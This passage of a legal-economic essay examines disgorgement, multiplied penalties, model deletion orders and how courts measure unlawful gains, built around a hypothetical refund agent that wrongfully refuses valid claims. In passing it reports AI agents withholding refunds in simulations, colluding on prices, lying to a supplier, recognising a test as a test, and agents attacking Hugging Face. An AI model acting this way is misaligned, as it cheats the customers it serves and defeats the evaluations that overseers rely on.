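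Craswell argues that the multiplier is almost never strictly necessary. The calculation above assumes that the firm is equally likely to be liable no matter how it behaves, but in most legal systems worse offenders are more likely to be punished. If the alteration also reduces the firm's chance of being liable from 25% to 10%, its expected payments fall from $15,000 to $5,000, saving it $10,000 without any multiplier. If a court still multiplied the damages by four, the firm would save $40,000 and would have a reason to spend far more on the alteration than it is worth.

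The same could be true of refunds. An agent that wrongly refuses 400 claims may never attract attention, but one that refuses 40,000 will probably produce a lot of angry reviews. A retailer whose agent wrongly refuses fewer claims then reduces both the payment and the chance of having to make it. This weakens the case for large multipliers, but plain disgorgement is still not enough. If the retailer would give up only its gain when caught, it can still expect to profit as long as it has any chance of not being caught, even if that chance shrinks quickly as wrongful refusals increase.

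Courts also have trouble estimating p, because nobody knows how many offences go undetected. If the true figure is 0.3 and a court guesses 0.5, it will order $4 million and leave the retailer with an expected profit of $800,000. If it guesses 0.1, it will order $20 million. American antitrust law triples every victim's damages, so courts don't have to estimate p. Craswell thinks a single multiplier like this should usually be lower than the traditional formula suggests, because the chance of punishment rises with the seriousness of the offence.

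In securities cases, courts have resisted turning disgorgement into a penalty. Merschat (2025), in *(Dis)Incentivizing Securities Fraud*, describes rulings from 2020 to 2023 that weakened the remedy on the premise that it is equitable and so can't be punitive. If so, a court can't order g/p as disgorgement, and any amount above the gain has to come from a separate penalty.

### An occasional larger bill

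A court could also make the company pay more than its gain only some of the time. Huang's mixture of disgorgement and harm-based damages can do this, but for most of *The Equipoise Effect* Huang assumes that the company will definitely be held liable. To see what happens when it may escape, let h be the harm and m the chance that a court which catches the company will charge for harm instead of taking the gain. The company's expected profit is:

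g − p[mh + (1 − m)g]

= (1 − p)g + pm(g − h)

If p is 1, the first term disappears and leaves m(g − h), so even a small chance of paying for the harm determines whether breaking the law is profitable, as Huang argues. If p is 0.3 and m is 0.2, the retailer expects to make $1.4 million from the first term and lose $30,000 from the second, so the chance of paying for the harm barely reduces its expected profit.

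Huang recognises the problem and points to the multiplier as the classic solution. If a court divided both payments by p, the retailer would owe either $6.7 million or $8.3 million when caught, and would expect to lose $100,000 overall. The mixture can therefore replace some of the harm-based awards but can't make up for weak enforcement.

The same reasoning applies to penalties. Huang imagines a consumer agency that usually fines sellers of herbal supplements more than they made from false claims, but sometimes only takes their profits. If the agency catches every seller, fraud loses money on average. But if it caught only 30% of them, and four out of five of those caught paid only their $2 million gain, the fifth would have to pay more than $25 million for fraud to lose money on average.

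Judges might object to taking more than the gain, since some already think disgorgement is harsh. Huang cites a federal appeals court that refused to order it against the tobacco company Philip Morris, under a statute meant to prevent future violations, and a Supreme Court opinion in the Nebraska water case that calls it "strong medicine". That is an odd description of a remedy that only returns a company to where it started, but it makes more sense if courts sometimes take more than the gain. Huang quotes Mark Gergen, who says courts "sometimes fudge the factual issue" of how much profit came from the wrong, in order to deter. This may deter people, but it hides a penalty in a figure that is supposed to measure profit.

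### Fines of twice the gain

In the United States, section 3571(d) of Title 18, the federal criminal code, lets a judge fine an offender up to twice the gross gain from the offence or twice the gross loss to other people, whichever is greater. The judge can't impose this fine if calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

If the retailer's refusals were a federal crime, it could be fined up to twice its gain, or $4 million. Adding the $2 million it owes its customers brings the total to $6 million. That is less than the $6.7 million needed when the detection probability is 0.3, so the retailer would still expect to come out $200,000 ahead. If the court also treated the customers' wasted time as a financial loss, the maximum fine would rise to $5 million, and the retailer would expect to lose $100,000. So even the maximum fine may not deter a company that usually escapes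 detection, and a judge needn't impose the maximum.

The European Union's AI Act links fines to the gain much more loosely. Article 99 lists financial benefits gained, or losses avoided, among the factors that regulators should consider when they set a fine. Others include the company's size and whether it acted intentionally. The maximum doesn't depend on the gain. For the practices that the Act bans outright, it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. A company with a turnover of €400 million that made €100 million from a banned practice could therefore be fined €35 million at most. Unless some other law took the rest, it would keep €65 million even if regulators caught it every time. (The retailer would probably have little to fear from the AI Act in any case, because refusing valid refunds is mainly a matter for consumer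 law.)

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

The American rule applies only after a criminal conviction, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind. If the AI agent acted alone and no manager knew, there may be nobody whose state of mind could make the company guilty.

One proposal is to treat an AI system like an employee. American companies are already criminally responsible for crimes their employees commit in the course of their work and for the company's benefit. The law scholar Mihailis Diamantis would extend this to AI systems that a company controls and whose actions benefit it. Courts would infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

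In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) prefers a new offence to Diamantis's approach. Slabe objects that this approach ignores how good the company's safeguards were and that the pattern could be hard to prove. Prosecutors would also have to fit an AI system's conduct to the elements of crimes written for people.

Under Slabe's proposal, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company "developed and deployed" the system. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The proposal is modelled on a British offence, created in 2023, that makes a large organisation guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable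 procedures to prevent fraud.

Slabe's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe thinks was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. When victims have reason not to sue, a private lawsuit is less likely to take anything from a wrongdoer, so the case for a public prosecutor is strong. Slabe also wants the public condemnation that comes with a conviction, and court orders that could withdraw a model or put a company on probation.

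The proposal fits developers better than deployers. OpenAI built the models and was running them, and Slabe would count internal use as deployment. The refund retailer deployed an agent but may not have developed anything, so on the natural reading of "developed and deployed" it would fall outside the offence. Changing "and" to "or" would include it. The retailer would then have to show that it took reasonable precautions, which would be hard because nobody had read any of the logs.

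Slabe doesn't say how large the fine should be. If Congress created the offence without setting a special limit, the rule of twice the gain or loss would presumably apply. A prosecutor could then take more than the gain from a careless company without proving that any manager knew about the refusals.

### When courts punish the wrong company

Large sanctions do the most damage when courts make mistakes. Suppose an honest competitor of the retailer uses an agent that pays every valid claim and saves $250,000 a year on staff. Each year, there is a 5% chance that a court will misread its records and conclude that it kept $2 million unlawfully. If the court orders only disgorgement, the risk costs the competitor $100,000 a year on average, and the agent is still worth using. If the court orders $6.7 million, the risk costs about $333,000 a year, more than the agent saves. The competitor would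 do better to go back to human clerks, or to have the agent pay every claim, including fraudulent ones.

Craswell explains that this problem arises when a careful company might still have to pay. Each increase in the penalty then pushes the company to be more careful, and eventually it will be too careful. If the legal standard is clear and courts never misapply it, a company can avoid the penalty completely by complying, so in theory even an infinite penalty would not discourage anything lawful.

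Slabe accepts part of this objection. The defence of reasonable precautions exists partly because a rule that convicts careful AI companies along with careless ones would deter useful work. But the company has to prove the defence, so one that took sensible precautions but kept poor records could still lose. Slabe replies that the company has the evidence, and that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about". This is more plausible for a lab with a large compliance department than for a company with twelve employees.

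Clear rules about precautions would help more than smaller fines. If a regulator required a shop using a refund agent to have a person check 100 refusals a month and correct any pattern of errors, honest shops would know how to avoid penalties and courts would be less likely to make mistakes. A large penalty for ignoring that rule would do much less harm than the same penalty for breaching a vague duty to use AI responsibly.

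### Destroying the model

American regulators can also use a model deletion order to make a company lose more than its profit. The FTC first issued one in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' personal information and used it to train algorithms for targeting adverts. The order, quoted in *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), required the company to delete the data and everything derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations", even where the data was only one source among several.

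The FTC didn't apply the remedy consistently at first. The same year, it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but let it keep the algorithms. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, dissented, partly because the fine would not remove the value the data had added to YouTube's predictions. From 2021, the agency regularly required deletion.

| Year | Company | What the FTC objected to |
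|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Harvesting Facebook users' data under false pretences |
| 2021 | Everalbum | Misleading users about face recognition and the deletion of their photos |
| 2022 | WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app |
| 2023 | Ring | Unlawfully reviewing customers' videos |
| 2023 | Edmodo | Violating the privacy of school pupils |
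| 2024 | Rite Aid | Unfair use of face recognition |
| 2024 | Avast | Selling browsing data after promising to block tracking |

Some of these companies also had to pay. WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million in penalties, according to DataEthics' *Deceptive Data Practices Can Lead to AI Model Destruction*, and Avast paid $16.5 million. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* describes another 2023 settlement, in which Amazon had to delete children's data, location data and voice recordings.

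The FTC has since become less keen on strong remedies against AI companies. In 2024 it barred Rytr, whose AI tool drafted customer reviews, from offering any service for generating them, though it didn't order the company to delete its model. It set the order aside on 22 December 2025, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. Holland & Knight (2026) report that one of its reasons was that the original complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers would use the tool to break the law.

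The FTC may also move away from ordering companies to delete models. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said in March 2026 that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures". But the agency still ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data in June, after a breach that exposed the details of more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

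Deletion can cost a company far more than it gained by breaking the law. Suppose the retailer spends $4 million training its own advert model on the purchase histories of five million customers, and 50,000 of them, or 1%, never gave the consent the law requires. If every history is equally useful, the unlawful ones account for about $40,000 of the model's value. An order in the FTC's usual terms would require the retailer to delete the whole model. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and argues that it lacks the safeguards of real disgorgement, which must be proportionate to the gain and requires proof that the wrong caused the gain. Wilf-Townsend also worries that in private lawsuits, the threat of deletion could turn a small claim into a risk to the whole company.

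Deleting a model can also cost a company much less than it gained. If the retailer made $300,000 from a small model trained entirely on unlawful data, and can train a lawful replacement for $20,000, it will obey the order and still be $280,000 ahead. The remedy doesn't link the value of the model to the past profit or to the chance of getting caught. The FTC's orders against WW and Avast were better designed to deter because they also took money.

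Wilf-Townsend would have courts ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the company was, how much hardship deletion would cause, and whether a milder remedy would work. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article in the online law journal Jotwell, objects that putting a value on the data would bring back the measurement problems that made deletion attractive. That is a fair criticism, but a court doesn't need an exact figure to see that a company normally shouldn't lose a whole model because 1% of its data was unlawful.

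Kaminski adds that the FTC began using deletion more often as it was losing the power to take money under section 13(b) in *AMG*, and suggests that the commissioners may have been building a replacement. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion could survive that ruling because it restricts a company's future conduct and doesn't take past profits. The orders came from settlements between agencies and companies, so no court had ruled on this argument when the article appeared in 2025.

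### Unlawful data and harmful use

Christina Lee, a law scholar at George Washington University, argues that the orders contain "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics." Lee's article, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, is forthcoming in the UC Irvine Law Review, and Kaminski's review sets out its argument. One remedy deals with models built from unlawful data and, much like disgorgement, is meant to stop a company profiting from what it shouldn't have taken. The other deals with models that do harm when people use them, whatever data went into them. Lee compares it to a product recall.

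The FTC's case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is the turning point in Lee's account. Frazier and Lee (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws* that the FTC objected to the allegedly unfair way the chain used face recognition, not to unlawful data collection. The order also required Rite Aid to instruct third parties that had received its data to delete any models they had trained on it.

A regulator can recall a heater that catches fire even if the manufacturer was careful and isn't to blame, because the heater is still dangerous. Regulators and manufacturers often start with something milder, such as a warning label or a small repair, and stop sales only if that isn't enough. Lee thinks remedies for harmful AI should escalate in the same way. Frazier and Lee discuss alternatives to deletion, including injunctions, filtering a model's outputs, further training, and machine unlearning,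 which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

The refund agent is like the heaters, because its fault is that it refuses claims it should pay. Nobody has suggested that its training data was unlawful. A recall would let a regulator fix or withdraw the agent without proving what any manager knew. But it would leave the retailer with the $2 million, so it could only supplement an order to pay.

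### What could a retailer delete?

A retailer that rents its model from a developer has very little to destroy, because the model is on the developer's computers. Thousands of other businesses may be using the same model to answer emails or book appointments. Lee criticises model deletion because it may barely affect the wrongdoer, who can be elsewhere in the supply chain, and may hurt innocent companies that use the same underlying model for something else.

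The retailer could delete its instructions to the agent, but those might be a single paragraph telling it to maximise profit, which someone could quickly rewrite. The retailer could also close its account with the developer and open one with a competitor. Deleting the agent's logs would do harm, because they show which customers the retailer owes.

Deletion would matter more if the retailer had customised the rented model, for example by training it further on the retailer's own past refund decisions and rewarding it for keeping costs down. The habit of refusing valid claims might then be partly in the settings produced by that training. A court could order the retailer to destroy those settings without affecting the developer's original model. This would be a sensible way to correct the problem but a weak punishment, because repeating the training might cost a few thousand dollars.

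If the retailer had unlawfully passed its customers' messages to the developer, and the developer had used them to train its next general model, an order with the same terms as the Rite Aid order would require the retailer to ask the developer to delete that model. The developer would presumably refuse, since the request would come from a customer and the order wouldn't bind the developer. If a court did have power over the developer and applied the "no bad bytes" rule literally, the developer could lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because it had trained the model on one retailer's refund emails.

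A ban on using agents for refunds would fit the retailer's case better. It would resemble the FTC's original order against Rytr and would work whichever model the retailer rented. If the agent saves the retailer $250,000 a year on staff, a two-year ban would cost it $500,000. With disgorgement added, getting caught would leave the retailer worse off than obeying the law. But if the chance of detection is 0.3, the retailer would still expect to make $1.25 million from the refusals.

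## Whether the gain can be measured

Disgorgement and any penalty that multiplies the gain require knowing how much the retailer gained, but a ban doesn't. The $2 million gain in the refund example is assumed. A real court would have to work out the figure from the retailer's records, and the retailer's lawyers would contest it.

### The profit a lawful company would have made

The court first has to estimate what the company would have earned by obeying the law. For refunds, it could start with the year before the company started using the agent. If human clerks refused 20,000 claims that year and the agent refused 60,000 out of a similar number, the extra 40,000 refusals, at $50 each, come to $2 million. But the clerks may have paid a lot of fraudulent claims, or the retailer may have sold more faulty toasters this year. If the records survive, it is better to check the claims themselves,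 because the law and the retailer's own policy determine which ones it should have paid.

The retailer might propose a more favorable baseline, arguing that if it had expected to pay every valid claim, it would have cut its returns period from 60 days to 30 and lawfully refused 10,000 of the 40,000 claims. That would reduce the gain by $500,000. A court should reject this argument for customers who bought under the 60-day promise, since the retailer owed them refunds on those terms.

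The gain from price-fixing is harder to measure, because no policy document states the competitive price. The shop in the drinks cartel charges $2.15 for a bottle that would have cost $1.90 under competition. If it pays $1.50 a bottle and sells 900 bottles at the higher price instead of 1,000 at the lower one, its customers overpay by 900 × $0.25, or $225. The shop's profit rises by only $185, from $400 to $585, because it loses the 40 cents it would have made on each of the other 100 bottles.

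Estimates of what pricing software costs people tend to measure the overcharge. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that the software cost renters an average of $70 a month in buildings that used it, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains that the council took the rents landlords would charge if everyone using the same software maximised profit together, and subtracted the rents a model predicted if each landlord did so alone.

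The $3.8 billion estimate depends heavily on how readily tenants move out when the rent rises, which the economists had to approximate. It also depends on landlords following the software closely enough to act as a group. RealPage called the report "riddled with flawed assumptions" and complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025). Even if the estimate is exactly right, it doesn't equal the landlords' gain, because higher rents also leave some flats empty.

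The court must then separate the unlawful profit from the lawful profit. The retailer's adverts might have brought in $800,000, when adverts that ignored purchase histories would have brought in $500,000. Only the $300,000 difference is unlawful gain. The clearest evidence would be a test in which a random tenth of customers saw adverts chosen without their purchase histories. Online retailers routinely run tests like this.

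### Which costs count

*Liu v. SEC* (2020) is the main American authority on costs. Charles Liu and Xin Wang raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors for a cancer treatment centre they never built. The trial court ordered them to give up almost everything they had raised, without deducting what they had spent.

The Supreme Court ruled that disgorgement must not exceed net profits, so courts have to separate legitimate expenses from those that are "wholly fraudulent", a phrase quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Liu v. SEC*. McDermott's *Supreme Court Limits Disgorgement in SEC Enforcement Actions* notes that the Court thought lease payments and cancer-treatment equipment were likely to be deductible. But a defendant may get no deductions if the "entire profit of a business or undertaking" comes from the wrong. The opinion in *Liu v. SEC. & Exch. Comm'n* (2020) sent the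 case back for the lower courts to apply these principles to Liu and Wang, because the parties hadn't fully argued the point.

In the advert example, the unlawful targeting might bring in $900,000 of extra sales. The goods cost the retailer $540,000 and delivery costs $60,000, which leaves $300,000. The retailer also asks to deduct $100,000 as a share of its head-office rent. Under the rule, the court should refuse, because the retailer would have paid the same rent without the adverts and is still $300,000 better off.

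It is less clear whether to deduct the $20,000 the retailer paid a consultant to hide the consent box. The payment reduced the retailer's profit to $280,000, but its only purpose was to break the law, so a court could refuse to deduct it. The retailer would then pay $20,000 more than it gained, which is a small penalty and hard to object to.

### Who has to prove the figure

In American courts, an agency needs only a reasonable approximation of the profit that a violation caused. The defendant then has to show that the figure is wrong, and any remaining uncertainty counts against the defendant, whose conduct created it. Section 51 of the Restatement has a similar rule. In *SEC v. First City Financial* (1989), for example, a company had bought shares in an oil firm without disclosing its stake on time. The SEC claimed the profit on the shares bought after the deadline, about $2.7 million,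 and a federal appeals court accepted that figure.

This partly solves the problem of missing logs. If the retailer has deleted its records, the agency could point to 60,000 refusals worth $3 million and ask the retailer to show which ones were lawful. If it couldn't, it might have to pay the whole $3 million, so deleting the logs would cost it $1 million instead of saving it money.

The same rule would be harsh on a retailer that lost its logs in a fire. A court could reasonably ask the agency to try to estimate the gain first, for example by comparing the refusals with the clerks' record from the year before, and make the retailer bear only the uncertainty that remains.

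### Reading 600 refusals

With the logs intact, an expert could draw a random sample of 600 from the 60,000 refusals and check each against the receipt and the returns policy. At three minutes each, that would take 30 hours. If 400 were wrongful, the best estimate is that two thirds of all the refusals were, or 40,000 claims worth $2 million.

The sample might be unlucky, so the expert would also report a margin of error. For a share w of wrongful refusals in a sample of n, the usual formula at 95% confidence is:

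margin = 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n)

With w = 2/3 and n = 600, the margin is about 3.8 percentage points. The share of wrongful refusals is then between 62.9% and 70.4%, and the gain is between $1.89 million and $2.11 million. If the expert drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. A sample of 60 would give a range of $1.64 million to $2.36 million.

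The midpoint is better than the lower figure, $1.89 million, though a cautious judge might order the lower one. If courts always chose the lower figure, companies could count on keeping part of their gain. A retailer that thinks $2 million is too much can dispute it by paying someone to read the other 59,400 refusals.

The margin of error accounts only for chance differences between samples. If the expert misjudges 5% of the valid claims and 5% of the invalid ones, the sample will on average show 65% wrongful refusals instead of 66.7%, and the estimate will be $50,000 too low. A larger sample would narrow the margin but would not correct this error.

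A sample of refusals also misses claims that were ignored or never made. An agent that ignores emails, as Claude Opus 5 considered doing in its simulated shop, may never log a decision. Customers who read angry reviews may not file a claim. If 3,000 people with valid claims gave up before filing, the retailer kept another $150,000, and its logs have no record of them.

Losing customers lowers the retailer's net gain. Suppose 5,000 of the wronged customers take their business elsewhere, and each would have brought in $24 of profit. The retailer loses $120,000, and its net gain falls to $1.88 million. A strict calculation of net profit would deduct that loss, but the retailer still owes $2 million in refunds, since customers are owed their money whether or not they keep shopping there.

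### Jane Street's 21 days

The retailer's lawful and unlawful refusals are separate decisions, but in trading, the same position can earn lawful and unlawful profits at once. India's securities regulator, SEBI, faced this problem in July 2025, when it accused Jane Street, an American firm that trades with algorithms, of manipulating share indexes. SEBI doesn't blame an AI agent for the trades, but a court would face the same difficulties if an agent had made them.

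SEBI's interim order, reproduced in full in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), impounded ₹4,843.57 crore (a crore is 10 million). Bloomberg's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) puts that at about $503 million.

Most of the case concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, and options whose value depends on it. The order gives this account of 17 January 2024. In the morning, Jane Street bought ₹4,370 crore of bank shares and futures, which held the index up. At the same time, it built options positions 7.3 times as large that would pay off if the index fell. In the afternoon, it sold the shares and futures, pushing the index down. It lost money on them but made ₹735 crore on the options.

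To find such days, SEBI ranked Jane Street's trading days from January 2023 to March 2025 by profit on Bank Nifty options and took the top 30. It narrowed these to 17, added one from an earlier review, and later added three from May 2025, when the firm was trading options on another index. It then counted all the firm's index options profit on those 21 days as unlawful.

It also refused to deduct ₹199.7 crore that the firm had lost on the shares and futures, calling the loss a "mala fide cost" of the scheme. Jane Street's actual gain was smaller by that amount, about 4% of the total. An American court might reach the same result under *Liu* by treating the losses as an expense of the fraud itself.

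The larger question is whether manipulation produced all of the options profit. Hardik (2026), in *Disgorgement Under Section 11B of the SEBI Act*, points out that the order accepts hedging and arbitrage as legitimate. India's Securities Appellate Tribunal has held that SEBI must prove a causal link between the wrong and the sum it takes. That was easy in an earlier case, *Immix Trade*, because nine connected companies had bought one company's shares on a single day solely to inflate the price of futures they held, so there was no lawful profit to separate. Jane Street had many positions, and a false move in the index would have changed the value of all of them. Hardik thinks the tribunal's existing test doesn't settle whether the increase in value of an otherwise lawful position counts as profit from the manipulation.

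The order's totals give a crude idea of how much this matters. Jane Street made ₹17,319 crore on Bank Nifty options over the 27 months, including ₹4,474 crore on the 18 suspect days in that period. On the other roughly 540 days, it made about ₹24 crore a day. If it would have earned that much lawfully on each of the 18 days, about a tenth of its profit on those days shouldn't count as unlawful gain. But options expired on the suspect days, and the firm traded most heavily on expiry days, so its lawful profit might have been much higher. SEBI also says it has yet to investigate the other days, so the ₹24 crore may not all be lawful.

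Choosing from the most profitable days may also inflate the figure. Some of those days were probably profitable partly through luck. If the firm lost money using the same strategy on other days, the calculation omits those losses.

SEBI tried to measure how hard Jane Street pushed prices. It compared the price of each of the firm's trades with the last traded price and added up the differences. For the morning of 17 January, this method put the firm's effect on the index at +49,048 points and everyone else's at −49,194. The result is good evidence that Jane Street kept buying above the going price, but it can't be used to work out where the index would have been without the firm. The index opened at 46,574, so subtracting Jane Street's points would put it below zero.

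Jane Street denies manipulation. Bloomberg reports that the firm told the tribunal in October 2026 that the shares in the index rose or fell regardless of its trading, and that they had risen when it sold. The firm has deposited the money but hasn't resumed trading in India.

SEBI and Jane Street are still arguing over records. Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026) quotes SEBI as saying it has handed over the prices, quantities and times of the trades, leaving out only the counterparties' names. Jane Street says it needs more for its defence. The tribunal reserved its decision on this on 21 October, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and SEBI says the matter is still at the investigative stage. The ₹4,843.57 crore is therefore still an alleged gain, more than a year after SEBI impounded it.

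### Amazon's own estimate

Sometimes the company has already calculated the gain. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, partly over a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. The algorithm allegedly identified products whose prices other online shops would raise if Amazon did, raised Amazon's prices for those products, and kept them high after the other shops followed.

Publishers Weekly's *Taking a Closer Look at the FTC Lawsuit Against Amazon* (2023) reports that Amazon itself estimated that Nessie added $334 million to its profits in 2018, including nearly $57 million from books. For 2016 to 2018 the estimate was over $1 billion. A court would find it hard to ignore a company's own figure, particularly one from before the lawsuit, when it had no reason to exaggerate the gain to a regulator. (A team that wanted to keep its project going might have exaggerated it to the boss.)

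Amazon also switched Nessie off and back on more than once, according to Publishers Weekly. This looks like a natural experiment, because an economist could compare prices and profits with the algorithm on and off, without having to model a hypothetical market.

Comparing prices with Nessie on and off is an imperfect way to measure its effect. Insurance Journal (2023) reports the FTC's allegation that Amazon paused Nessie during Prime Day and the Christmas shopping season, when more people were watching. Both periods have heavy discounts and unusual demand, so lower prices then don't prove that the algorithm raised prices at other times. Rivals may also have kept their higher prices for a while after Amazon switched Nessie off, which would make the comparison understate Nessie's effect.

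Amazon also disputes the baseline. Its spokesperson said the tool was meant to stop price matching from setting unsustainably low prices. If so, Amazon would have had to correct those prices somehow, and would have earned part of the $1 billion lawfully anyway.

The $1 billion measures Amazon's gain, not shoppers' total loss, although ABC 17 News' headline, *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*, presents it as the loss. If other shops raised their prices too, their customers also overpaid, and taking Amazon's gain wouldn't recover the money that went to those shops.

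No court has decided whether Nessie was unlawful. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that a judge in Seattle is due to try the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. That date may slip, since Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to keep it, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. After *AMG*, the FTC probably couldn't use the figure to take Amazon's profit in this suit even if it won.

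### Running the agent again

An AI agent can leave better records than a human clerk, with every claim, receipt and reply in one file. Jane Street's case suggests that better records won't settle many disputes. SEBI had minute-by-minute data on every trade, but the main dispute is still about what would have happened if the firm had traded differently.

A court can try to measure the gain by having an expert rerun the software. The expert could give the same model the same 60,000 claims, add an instruction to pay every valid one, and see what changes. This test wouldn't work on a clerk, who would remember handling the claims the first time and know what the court was looking for.

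For refunds, checking the claims directly gives the right answer, $2 million. A replay adds little and could even mislead. Suppose the replayed agent pays 39,700 of the valid claims and, by mistake, 1,500 invalid ones, for a total of $2.06 million. Treating that total as the retailer's gain from the original refusals would count the 1,500 invalid claims, which the retailer had a right to refuse, and leave out the 300 valid ones that the replayed agent missed, which the retailer should have paid.

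Replays would be more useful for prices and negotiations, where no rule gives a correct answer to each decision, but they are also less reliable there because other people react to what the agent does. If the agent lied to a soda supplier, the log contains only the supplier's replies to the lie. To replay the negotiation with an honest offer, an expert would need a second model to play the supplier, and the result would depend on how hard that model bargained.

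A new case against Amazon could raise the same difficulty. On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states accused the company of secretly raising prices in its advertising auctions. Reuters' *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026) reports the FTC's claim that this cost advertisers $20 billion or more. The Alaska Department of Law's *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Announces a Multi-Agency Lawsuit Against Amazon* (2026) puts the number of advertisers at about 1.2 million. TechSpot's *FTC sues Amazon over alleged $20 billion scheme* reports that Amazon allegedly set a higher minimum price for some adverts after the bidding had ended, instead of relying only on the second-highest bid.

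Replaying those auctions would be easy, but it could overstate the overcharge. If the top two bids were $2.00 and $1.20 and the hidden minimum raised the price to $1.70, a replay would put the overcharge at 50 cents. Advertisers who track their spending may already have lowered their bids because adverts were costing too much. Without the hidden minimum they might have bid more, and the true overcharge would be less than 50 cents. Amazon could use this argument to support its claim that the lawsuit misunderstands how advertisers make decisions.

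The gain from a cartel is even harder to measure. An expert might rerun one shop's agent with a rule against discussing prices, while its rivals keep charging the $2.15 in their logs. That agent could then charge $2.14 and take most of their customers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Andon's arena. Its lawful profit would look so large that the shop would seem to have gained nothing from the cartel. The expert could instead rerun every shop's agent under the rule, but the agents might still arrive at inflated prices without discussing them. The estimate of the competitive price might then also be too high.

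Agents also behave differently from run to run. In Andon's arena, Opus 5 seems to have saved about $108 a run by withholding refunds. If the profit from a single run had a standard deviation of $2,000, an expert would need about 2,600 runs with the rule and 2,600 without it to get the margin of error down to $108. That may be affordable when simulating a vending machine, but it would be less so for a supermarket with thousands of suppliers.

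The parties would also dispute the wording of the rule, because "pay every valid claim" and "never upset a customer" would produce very different profits. The agent might recognise the replay as a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the trial.

A court could deal with some of these problems by fixing the wording and the number of runs before anyone sees a result, and by ordering the developer to preserve the model. But a replay seems better for checking another estimate than for producing the only one. A live experiment is stronger evidence. If the retailer had randomly assigned 5% of its customers to an agent with stricter instructions from the start, the court could see how real people had responded.

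### Gains that aren't cash yet

All of these methods assume that the company has already received the money. Some of the most valuable gains may come later.

Suppose a shop's agent falsely tells people that a competitor has run out of a product, and 10,000 of them buy from the shop instead, bringing in $80,000 of profit in the first year. If 30% of the remaining customers leave each year, the shop can expect about $267,000 from them in the long run. If a court takes only the $80,000, the shop keeps most of the total. But somebody who still shops there four years later probably does so because they like the shop, not because of the lie. A court could reasonably stop counting the profits once the customers had had a fair chance to learn the truth and go back to the competitor.

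Unlawfully collected data is harder to value because companies rarely sell it on its own. The court might use the price of a licence if similar data is on the market. Otherwise it could ask an expert to retrain the model without the data and compare the two versions. If the original answers 91% of customers' questions correctly and the new one 90%, the data contributed one percentage point. The court still wouldn't know how much money that point earned, because it might have made no difference to sales or won the company a large contract.

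Capability gained through unlawful testing is even harder to value. In California's case against OpenAI, for example, a court might have to decide how much sooner a model reached the market because of the company's allegedly unsafe tests, and then how much the extra time was worth. The reasonable-approximation rule doesn't help much if the agency can't produce a sensible first estimate. For gains like these, a penalty set by statute is probably less misleading than a precise-looking profit figure.

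### Dividing the gain between deployer and developer

An agent's misconduct can also make money for the developer that built its model, and the amount depends on the contract. If the retailer pays its developer 10 cents a claim, the 60,000 refusals bring the developer $6,000. The retailer would have paid the same for an honest agent, so it can't deduct the fee from its $2 million gain. If the developer instead takes 10% of what the agent saves, it receives $200,000 from the wrongful refusals, and the retailer keeps $1.8 million.

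*Liu* suggests that each company should normally give up only its own profit. The Supreme Court Decision Syllabus describes the traditional practice, in which courts ordered wrongdoers to pay individually unless they were partners in "concerted wrongdoing". So an agency with a good claim against both companies could ask for $1.8 million from the retailer and $200,000 from the developer. It shouldn't get $2 million from the retailer and another $200,000 from the developer, because the refusals produced only $2 million in total.

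The customers can still demand the full $2 million from the retailer, because the retailer owed them refunds. The retailer would then have to try to recover the developer's share, and its contract may not allow that.

A court could treat the two companies as partners if the developer advertised the savings knowing its agent refused valid claims. It could then order either company to pay the whole $2 million, which would matter a great deal if the retailer had gone bankrupt. SEBI made four Jane Street companies jointly responsible for the money it impounded, but they belong to one group and SEBI says they acted together. A shop that rents a model through a website has no such relationship with the developer.

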